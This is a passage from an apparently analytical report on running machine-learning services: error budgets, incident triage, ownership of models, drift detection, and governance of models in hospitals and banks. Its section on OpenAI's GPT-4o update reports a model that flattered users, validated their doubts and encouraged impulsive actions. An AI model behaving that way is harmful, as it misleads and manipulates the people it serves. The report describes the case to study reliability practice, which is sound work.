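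This is good evidence that a team running a large pipeline needs strong general engineering skills, but weaker evidence about AI services today, because it covers one pipeline at one company up to 2020. A retailer that rents its language model has no training cluster to maintain, so it avoids many of the failures that dominated at Google. According to the course notes, the share of failures specific to machine learning should also rise as the surrounding tools mature.

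The sample probably also leaves out some failures, because an outage enters a study like this only if somebody noticed it and wrote it up. A model that becomes slightly worse each month may never lead to an incident report, since its decline is harder to notice than a scheduler stopping.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) divides pipeline failures into six recurring classes. Only one concerns the model itself, but three of the others (poor data, changes to the data's format and changes at its source) can also ruin a model's predictions. Upstream teams often change a format without notice. The fault then lies with people who may not know that the model exists, and the model's owner has to persuade them to fix it. McGlohon advises making sure that data owners know where and when a model needs their data, and agreeing in advance on whom to contact when something goes wrong.

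### Why models are harder to run this way

The refund agent that paid 400 customers twice in one night answered every request on time. If its SLO covered only availability, the incident would have used none of its error budget. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and the SLO also requires 99.9% of them to be correct. The budget for errors is then ten wrong refunds a month, and the 400 duplicate refunds would have used 40 months' worth.

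Refund payments are easy to monitor because the retailer can check them against its orders. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), Murphy and Underwood argue that an alert needs a specific measurement with a stable threshold, and that models often provide neither. In their example, a test asks how many legs humans have and expects the answer "two". A newer model replies that most people have two but some have one or none, which is a better answer, but the test records a deviation. Even response time is hard to set a threshold for, since a model may reasonably take much longer to summarise hundreds of pages than to assess an insurance application.

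The correct answer may also arrive too late. Customers typically have one to three months to dispute a card payment, so a bank with a fraud model may not know until June how much of its March error budget it used. A feature freeze would then come months after the releases that made it necessary.

Teams can measure users' approval instead, but users sometimes approve of the wrong thing. Murphy and Underwood cite an OpenAI release that was meant to make a model's personality more intuitive but made it flattering and insincere. Short-term user feedback had supported this behaviour. If a reliability target had been based on such feedback, the service might still have had plenty of error budget left.

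When a failure doesn't breach the SLO, the first warning usually comes from people. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021) describes a fictional online yarn shop. Customers have complained of "weird" search results for several days, and the finance department reports that revenue is down, but no automatic alert has gone off. An engineer finds nothing wrong with the model or the servers. The cause is that warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn, and the main supplier has run out of it. To work this out, the engineer has to talk to support, finance, retail managers, modelling engineers and reliability engineers.

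Ordinary software can also fail like this. Google's rewritten *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. Such failures are probably more common with models, because a model can work exactly as built and still give poor answers when the world changes.

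It is also unclear who should respond when a model's quality drops. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, describes a platform at Google that grew to serve dozens of teams with hundreds of models. A model's developers know what it should do, but once the model is stable, the cause of a drop is often a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting, which the reliability team understands better. Underwood called the question of who should respond "unsolved", and Murphy and Underwood were still asking it four years later. Google did at one point have reliability engineers test model quality, but those engineers had worked alongside the model builders for a long time.

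Underwood's proposal resembles a lighter readiness review. Teams can train and run experimental models with few targets and no outside approval. Once a model has been shown to work, its owners can ask to promote it to production, where it gets SLOs and support during incidents. Events that count against the model include incomplete data, stuck training, failure to load and a significant change in quality. Monitoring for changes in quality avoids defining good quality in absolute terms, but a slow decline could stay below the threshold for a long time.

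A repair can be slow even after somebody has found the problem and accepted responsibility for it. Murphy and Underwood note that building a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars, and that even changing a model's standing instructions can require days or weeks of testing. A team that has used up its error budget may therefore be unable to recover quickly, however many engineers it moves from features to repairs. It may have to switch the model off or restrict what it does, which requires more authority than postponing a release.

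Interviews in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) suggest that teams deal with much of this through organisation. The researchers found that keeping models running was highly manual, although they had expected engineers to be able to automate most of it. Engineers relied on on-call rotations, hand-written rules and close teamwork. SRE's practice of naming who is on call therefore seems to transfer to models better than its reliance on precise targets.

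AI is also changing the work of reliability teams. In DORA's 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with faster but less stable software delivery, and that instability would use up error budgets sooner. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when developers release dozens of AI-written changes in quick succession, going back to the last good version may undo important fixes made since. They recommend switches that turn off only the faulty feature.

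At Google, an AI agent now responds first to some alerts. It can fix minor incidents alone but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. When it can't find the cause of a problem, it passes the problem to a person. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent's actions at once. A company that copies this needs someone on call who understands the service well enough to judge the actions the agent proposes and has permission to press the button.

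## Incident response when the owner is known or unknown

When a deployed system fails, somebody has to notice (detection), find the team responsible (triage), work out the cause (diagnosis), stop the harm (mitigation) and prevent a recurrence (follow-up). Mitigation often comes before a proper repair. Chen, He and colleagues (2019) studied 20 online services at Microsoft in *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*. Engineers there first get a service working again, for example by restarting a faulty database server, and look for the underlying cause later.

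A missing owner can add delay at every stage:

- **Detection:** Nobody is checking the system, so the first report may come from a customer.
- **Triage:** The report passes between teams that each find the fault isn't theirs.
- **Diagnosis:** Whoever takes the job has to learn the system first.
- **Mitigation:** That person may not have permission to switch the system off, or may not know what else depends on it.
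- **Follow-up:** Nobody corrects the wrong decisions already made or repairs the underlying fault, so the incident can recur.

### A worked example

Suppose a model starts to make 200 wrong decisions a day. The company takes 14 days to notice, 5 days to find the model's owner and 1 day to fix the model. The fault lasts 20 days and causes 4,000 wrong decisions. If the company had known the owner from the start, the fault would have lasted 15 days and caused 3,000.

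| Situation | Days to detect | Days to find the owner | Days to fix | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner unknown | 14 | 5 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Owner known | 14 | 0 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Owner unknown, but faster detection | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Owner known and checking the model | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Someone switches the model off on detection | 14 | – | – | 2,800 |

In this example, an accurate register of owners prevents only a quarter of the errors, because most of them happen before anyone looks up the owner. Halving the detection time prevents more, even if the search for the owner still takes five days. An owner who checks the model reduces both the detection time and the search time.

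Anyone with the authority and a way to do it can switch the model off, even if its owner is unknown. Switching it off leads to slightly fewer errors than knowing the owner does, but the company then has to make the model's decisions some other way until the model is fixed.

These durations are invented, and a real fault may not cause errors at a steady rate. If the fault gets worse over time, the last days before the fix are the most harmful.

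### Incidents that go to the wrong team

Chen and colleagues found that between 4% and 92% of incident reports for each of 20 Microsoft services went to at least one wrong team. The rate was below 20% in 15 services and above 40% in the other five. *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (2019) found rates of 5% to 68% in eight services. It describes triage as a continuing discussion in which engineers from several teams revise the assignment until they get it right.

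It is harder to say how much delay reassignment causes. Chen and colleagues report that it increased triage time, meaning the time from the report to its arrival at the right team, by a factor of 10.16 on average, but this number probably doesn't measure delay. In each of the 20 services, the factor equals one divided by the reassignment rate, apart from rounding. The service that reassigned 4.11% of its reports has a factor of 24.32, and the one that reassigned 91.58% has a factor of 1.09. This pattern would result from counting triage time as zero whenever the first assignment was right, then dividing the average for reassigned reports by the average for all reports. The factor would then depend only on how rare reassignment was, not on how long it took.

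*Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, from nine months of incidents that involved the physical networking team of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. Misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those sent straight to the responsible team. Gao and colleagues warn that the sample is probably biased, because incidents that are hard to solve are also easier to misroute.

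Their other figures suggest that the bias is large. If misrouting explained the whole tenfold difference, sending these incidents directly to the right team would typically save about 90% of the time, but it would have saved more than half the time for only 20% of them. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect routing would still shorten mitigation by 32% for low-severity incidents and 47% for medium-severity ones. It would save only 0.15% for high-severity incidents, because every team joins in immediately at the highest severity. Better routing would also keep other teams from investigating faults that weren't theirs, which could eliminate an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day across Azure.

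Gao and colleagues then examined 200 rerouted incidents to find out why they had moved between teams. In 122 of them, engineers had reasonably suspected a team and called it in because the failing system depended on its component, but that component was working.

They also found that more teams get involved when none of them is responsible. In one case, a customer couldn't connect to a shared file store. Engineers ruled out the storage, the network, the load balancer (which spreads traffic across servers) and Azure's own firewalls before they discovered that the customer had misconfigured a firewall. An orphaned system would probably cause a similar search, since every team can truthfully report that its own part works. The customer could fix the firewall, but an orphaned system may have nobody who can make the repair.

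The Microsoft studies don't directly measure incident response for orphaned systems. In Chen and colleagues' incident reports, the difficulty was choosing the right team from more than 20,000, but an orphaned system may have no right team. Gilat and colleagues cite a survey of 300 security and IT professionals in which about half spent at least as much time coordinating repairs, including finding owners, as analysing risks. The survey is weak evidence because a vendor ran it, but it covers the search for owners as well as the choice between teams.

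Software can improve incident routing. A Scout is a program that uses one team's monitoring data to predict whether that team is responsible for an incident. The networking team's Scout had precision and recall of at least 98%. More recently, *Intelligent Triage Interpretable Incident Triage Workflow using LLM Extracted Triage* describes a language-model system that ran in Azure for more than six months, with accuracy 10 percentage points higher and shorter mitigation times. But each team builds its own Scout, so an orphaned system has nobody to build one. The orphaned system would benefit only indirectly, because other teams' Scouts would rule those teams out faster.

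### Repairs by people who don't know the code

The person handling an incident may be willing to fix it but have hardly worked on the code. In *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues*, Borg, Tornhill and Mones measured how long such developers take, using 7,307 bug reports and feature requests from 40 private code repositories at 18 companies. They defined a "marginal owner" as someone who had made less than 10% of the changes to a file, and graded each file's quality as healthy, warning or alert, with alert the worst.

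For changes of fewer than five lines, marginal owners took 45% longer in alert code than in healthy code, comparing medians. For changes of 20 lines or more, they took 93% longer in alert code than in warning code. Medium-sized changes showed no significant difference.

These figures compare marginal owners in better code with marginal owners in worse code, so they don't show how much longer changes take after a file loses an owner who knew it. Developers who had made more than 90% of a file's changes also had significantly different times at different levels of code quality. The study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that unfamiliar code takes longer to change if it is also badly written. Even this effect was statistically small, and only about 1% of the changes were to alert code.

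The penalty was also larger for new features than for bug fixes, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that companies may give newcomers particularly easy bugs. Companies can't choose an easy bug during an incident, so the study may understate the delay when an inexperienced person has to make an urgent repair.

The measured time began when a developer started work, so it leaves out any time spent finding that developer. How long a developer had been on the project had almost no relationship with how quickly they resolved an issue. Assigning a senior engineer who has never opened the file may therefore help less than a manager hopes. All three researchers work at CodeScene, which sells the tool that graded the code.

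### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

Sometimes a warning arrives in time but goes to people who have no duty to act on it. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the events.

Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the part of the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on the eighth server that setting started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

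From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the order-routing software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. In the next 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

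Knight received warning e-mails almost an hour and a half before the failure, roughly twice as long as the failure lasted. The SEC concluded that making these e-mails part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. Sending them to a larger group would probably have made no difference, because the recipients had no reason to think that acting on them was their job.

The SEC's case was about missing controls, though, and its order doesn't discuss who owned the software. A second technician checking the installation could also have prevented the failure. Once trading began, detection was no longer the main problem, because senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit didn't stop trades automatically, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Engineers then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In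 one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

Knight had no procedure to guide staff during such an incident, and the SEC found that engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Someone who didn't understand Power Peg could have limited the losses by disconnecting the system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

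### Incidents in language-model services

Monitoring software catches most incidents in ordinary cloud services. Zhuangbin Chen and colleagues (2020) reported that Microsoft raised alerts for 97% of incidents automatically, but some critical ones went unnoticed at first because the system or its customers behaved unexpectedly.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 high-severity incidents in a Microsoft service that runs language models and found that monitoring had detected about 74% of them. This figure covers only severe incidents, so it isn't directly comparable with the 97%. The incidents that monitoring didn't detect, about a quarter, are the ones most likely to last longer in a service that nobody watches.

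Repairing an incident often doesn't require knowledge of the model. About 60% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues analysed were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model to produce answers, and many of these were timeouts. Only about 28% of incidents needed an urgent code change. Engineers resolved many of the others by redirecting traffic, rebalancing the servers or adding capacity. A competent on-call engineer with the right permissions could take most of these steps for an unfamiliar model.

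A timeout is easy to detect, since the user gets no answer. It is much harder to detect a service that responds promptly with worse answers. Accounts from two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, show how long this can take:

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flattering ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 5 days |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with the rollout complete by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
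| Anthropic: visible errors in Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 January 2026 | 13 January | About 2 hours in total |
| Anthropic: coding agent set to reason less | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Anthropic: coding agent lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Anthropic: coding agent told to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The January incident also involved misdirected requests. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), mismatched settings caused the load balancer to overload some of its servers. Requests failed visibly, and the disruption lasted about two hours across two incidents. In August 2025, the misdirected requests still got answers, and the fault lasted at least 30 days. Anthropic was responsible for the service both times, so a difference in ownership is unlikely to explain why the August fault lasted longer.

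### Anthropic's degraded responses

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The longest began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August, and one sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

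Anthropic's engineers mostly couldn't see the bad answers users were getting, because privacy controls limited their access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints increased on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

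Most of the delay came from detecting and diagnosing the problems, and Anthropic's engineers could act quickly once they knew what was wrong. On 2 September they identified the fault that produced stray characters, and they reversed the change that day. They also reversed another change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they couldn't reproduce the fault in that model. The account doesn't name who made these decisions or describe any trouble finding the right team.

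In December 2024, Anthropic engineers added a workaround for a fault that occasionally dropped a word or part of a word from Claude's output. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround in a rewrite because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to a departure or to unclear ownership, and the people who wrote the workaround might have made the same mistake, so the incident isn't clear evidence that the company had lost knowledge of its own code.

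Anthropic also had an experienced head of reliability, Todd Underwood, who had earlier co-written Google's study of machine learning outages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an apology from him. Anthropic then introduced more sensitive tests, began running quality tests continuously on the live service and improved its tools for investigating complaints, but it announced no change in who owned what.

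Quality faults returned in spring 2026, this time in the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic's internal use and tests didn't reproduce the faults at first, partly because some staff used a different version from the public. Two unrelated experiments also hid one of the faults, the agent's lost reasoning, from engineers.

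Anthropic deliberately reduced the agent's reasoning to make it respond faster. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default until the company reversed it. Being able to fix a problem is not enough if people don't realise that the setting is causing it.

Anthropic responded by having more staff use the public version, testing every change to the agent's standing instructions and making those changes easier to review and audit. It again said users' reports had allowed it to find the faults. This reliance on user reports is worrying for anyone running an agent without an owner. If the model behind the retailer's refund agent deteriorated in this way, the agent wouldn't report the problem and each customer would see only a strange refund decision, so somebody at the retailer would have to notice the pattern and report it.

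### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to release it, a decision it later called wrong.

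OpenAI responded fairly quickly after the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the faulty version.

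OpenAI evidently had people who could reverse the update, and in its account it doesn't mention any difficulty finding them. It also doesn't say who approved the release or whether any tester asked for a delay. OpenAI gave the testers' concerns less weight than the measurements. An owner with full authority might have made the same decision on the same evidence.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when the measurements looked good. This comes closer to a change in ownership than anything in Anthropic's accounts, because somebody now has to make that decision. OpenAI doesn't say who will make it, or whether the testers can block a launch themselves.

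## Model drift and who notices it

The quality faults at Anthropic and OpenAI each began with a change the company had made, which engineers could look for and reverse. Drift happens when the cases a model receives change, so there may be nothing to reverse.

### Two ways for the data to change

A predictive model takes inputs *x*, such as the value of a refund claim and the customer's history, and estimates an outcome *y*, such as whether the claim is fraudulent. Its training data come from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Drift means that live cases come from a different joint distribution. Since

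$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

the change can come through the mix of inputs, P(*x*), through the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*y* | *x*), or through both.

*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2022) illustrates two kinds of drift with a model that predicts whether a New York taxi passenger will tip more than 20%. Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), as on New Year's Eve, when more rides start near Times Square but any given ride is as likely as before to earn a high tip. Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), as in a recession, when passengers tip less for the same rides. Researchers use many other names for kinds of drift, often with conflicting definitions, but Shankar and Parameswaran argue that all of them involve at least one of these two.

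The retailer's fraud model could face both kinds of shift. Furniture claims are a covariate shift, and the model will do badly mainly because its training data included few of them, so more examples should help. Fraudsters who learn to imitate honest customers cause a concept shift, which makes the old examples misleading, so training on more of them won't help.

### Labels that arrive late

The obvious way to detect drift is to compare the model's predictions with the correct answers, called labels, but labels often arrive late. In a small example from Shankar and Parameswaran, a model makes three predictions and gets the last one wrong. Its measured accuracy is still 100% after the third prediction and falls to 67% only when the third label arrives.

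Labels for a fraud model can arrive months late, and some never arrive. If the refund agent pays a fraudster who convincingly imitates an honest customer, nobody complains, and the retailer records the claim as honest. Measured accuracy could then look good during the kind of concept shift that costs the retailer the most.

Faults in the data can be just as hard to notice. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models at companies of various sizes. One recalled a code change that had reversed the correct answers in some training data. A reviewer caught it, but if it had gone live, it would have lowered accuracy only slightly, and the engineer could think of no way the team would have found it unless someone read the code out of curiosity. Another engineer described an input in which half the fields had been missing values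 for a long time.

### The population stability index

Without labels, a team can still check whether the inputs have changed. A common measure, especially in lending, is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides an input into bins and compares each bin's expected share of cases, *e*, usually from the training data, with its actual share, *a*, in recent data:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bins}} (a - e)\,\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

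The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the retailer divides refund claims into three bins by value, and the furniture launch brings in more expensive claims:

| Value of claim | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.102 |
| $50 to $100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over $100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.241 |

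The share of expensive claims has doubled, yet the PSI is about 0.24, just under the customary alarm level of 0.25. But RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, sets the upper limit for a moderate shift at 0.20, so the same data would fall into its highest band.

The PSI also depends on the bins. If the retailer had put all claims of $50 or more into one bin, the PSI would be 0.17, which is only moderate by either standard. Somebody has to choose the bins and the threshold, and then decide what to do about a reading of 0.24. Software can calculate the index every night, but if the alarm is set at 0.25, a reading of 0.24 will go unnoticed unless somebody checks the number.

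The PSI also doesn't measure harm. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest estimating live accuracy by weighting the model's accuracy on each group of cases in training by that group's share of live cases. Suppose the fraud model was right about 98% of cheap claims, 95% of middling ones and 85% of expensive ones. Its overall accuracy was 94.5% with the old mix and should be about 91.9% with the new one. On 10,000 claims a month, that is 260 extra mistakes, which a manager can weigh against the cost of retraining.

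This estimate assumes that accuracy within each group hasn't changed, so it can't detect concept shift, and neither can the PSI of the inputs. If fraudsters' claims start to look exactly like honest ones, and the overall mix stays the same, the PSI will be zero while losses rise.

### How often models get worse

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known estimate of how often models decay, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data without retraining. Quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

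The 91% figure is the share of combinations of dataset and model that showed some decline when nobody retrained the model, though people often quote it as the share of deployed models that fail. It doesn't measure how much the decline would have affected anyone. It is a reasonable guide to what happens to an orphaned model whose training has stopped, but a poor one for a model that a team still maintains.

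The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed were surprisingly relaxed about gradual drift. They worried more about sudden faults, such as missing or corrupted data. One engineer couldn't think of a good example of gradual drift. Another's company retrained its model every day, so it had no time to go stale. Other teams retrained anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval.

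Automatic retraining can therefore replace some of an owner's attention. An orphaned model that retrains itself every night may cope with drift better than an owned model that somebody updates once a year. But retraining needs fresh labels, which some engineers could get only from people. One company spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand. Retraining also doesn't update anything that people have set by hand. In one system, engineers had divided an input into ranges whose boundaries became useless as the data changed, causing faulty predictions.

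More recent evidence from medicine shows large gaps between performance in tests and in real use, though drift isn't always the cause. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored above 0.95 on public datasets but 0.70 once several hospitals used it. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The drop could mean that patients changed or, equally, that the public datasets were always too easy.

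### Alerts that nobody acts on

Most teams have monitoring. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed often put alerts on every input and output of a model, which leads to false alarms. A team that tracks 1,000 measures, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, will get an average of ten false alarms a day. With large datasets, standard statistical tests also flag differences too small to matter.

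Engineers ignored or silenced alerts. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and remembered only one time in years when someone had to get up at night to fix something. At a company where one dreaded alarm had gone off about 1,000 times, engineers had ignored it 45% of the time. The company was building another model to decide which alerts deserved attention.

None of the engineers said their company had solved this. One said the infrastructure was easy but "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the thresholds that trigger an alert. Another, in finance, had "no idea how well [models] actually perform on live data" because feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. That engineer valued drift measures mainly for explaining a fall in performance afterwards.

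An alert is useful only to someone who knows the model well enough to judge the alert. Six of the 18 engineers described on-call rotations in which one engineer had primary responsibility for each model at any time. One team put two people on each shift because new members panicked at the number of alerts and needed to watch a colleague first.

This knowledge is easy to lose. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers had to define limits on the data by hand, such as the highest plausible value of an input, and that this was unsustainable as the people who knew the limits left. They also describe undocumented "tribal knowledge" of pipelines, which builds up because teams rushing to fix bugs don't record every change. A successor who inherits 200 alerts without knowing why each one exists will probably either investigate far too many or mute them all, and muting seems more likely for the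 refund agent.

### Who evaluates models in hospitals

Hospitals are a useful case because many use predictive models for similar purposes, and US survey data cover who is accountable for evaluating them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. A larger share, 71%, had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy.

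Another 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about monitoring, leaving about 3% that said they did none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse who suspects that one has gone wrong will probably struggle to find out whom to tell.

Hospitals could name several groups as accountable for evaluation:

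| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Almost three quarters of hospitals named more than one group, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison is slightly too favourable, because each line of defence has a different job, whereas the survey question covered only one, evaluation. Four groups might divide that job sensibly, or each might assume that another is doing it, and the survey results don't show which.

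The figures are also self-reported, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Small changes in definition make a large difference. MedTech Dive reports a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them, while Chang and colleagues put the share that checked accuracy in 2023 at 80%. The 61% figure is close to the 63% that checked all or most of their models, so the two studies may differ only in how many models a hospital had to check to be counted.

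A sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, is the standard example of why hospitals should check models for themselves. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

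This wasn't evidence of drift, because nobody had shown that the model ever worked better at Michigan. The same hospital later had a clear case of drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began to raise spurious alerts. In April 2020, the committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI switched the model off. A single accountable group with the authority to stop the model seems to have been enough, even though the model belonged to an outside company and the hospital couldn't repair it.

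In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the supplier of their health records, so many are in Michigan's position. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, proposes that each institution appoint a Chief Health AI Officer to vet new models, monitor existing ones and retire those that perform poorly. It also suggests having staff check how clinicians use models day to day, much as hospital pharmacists check the use of drugs. The second suggestion may matter more for drift, because somebody on the ward is likely to notice odd predictions before they show up in a quarterly report.

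### Model roles in banking

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on who should watch a model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and the FDIC (2024) version divides the work among several roles. Developers build and test the model. The model owner is ultimately accountable for its use and performance, and must make sure it is validated. Validators check that the model works and should be independent enough to challenge the developers. Risk-control staff manage the validation process and have the authority to restrict a model's use.

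Users can also reveal drift when they override a model, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the model rejected. The guidance told banks to record and analyse these overrides, because a high rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means that the model needs revision. Tracking overrides is a simple way to detect concept shift early, since a loan officer may hear that a local employer is closing long before any loan defaults. For models that forecast far ahead, the guidance also recommended early-warning measures that start soon after launch, to supplement the slower comparison with real outcomes.

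The split guards against a developer judging their own work, but it makes the owner depend on other people to report problems. If a user overrides the model every day without recording it, the owner may never hear of the problem.

Regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new text from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies does not include the role of model owner. A bank could follow it by assigning development, validation and monitoring to three different people, without making anyone accountable for the result. The new guidance also puts less emphasis on structure, stating that the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

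The guidance is also softer. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change to national banks, says that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though banks can still face action for unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. For models that a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list them, monitor their performance and watch for signs that they have become important. That is sensible for a small forecasting model, but the owners of small models are also the easiest to lose track of.

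The April guidance excluded generative and agentic AI. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many of the questions themselves. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers these systems under the name "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. One of its six parts concerns who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may identify accountable executives and "use-case owners" and set monitoring thresholds based on how much harm a system could do.

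The framework therefore restores the role of owner, but assigns it by use instead of by model. This suits rented AI, because somebody at the bank decided to use the model for, say, card disputes, even though nobody there built it. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who monitors the system with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The second role comes close to combining attention and authority. But nearly every provision is worded as something a bank "may" do, and the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

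The evidence suggests that early signs of drift are ambiguous and that reading them takes knowledge teams often haven't written down. Losing the person with that knowledge should therefore delay detection, particularly for models that nobody retrains automatically. This is an inference, because neither the hospital survey nor the interviews with engineers compares models that have an owner with models that have none, and the bank guidance rests on supervisors' experience. No one knows how long the delay would be, but banks could estimate it from records they may already keep. They could measure the time between a model's first breach of a threshold and the first action anyone took, then compare models whose owner had recently left with similar models whose owner had stayed.

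### When the model changes and the world does not

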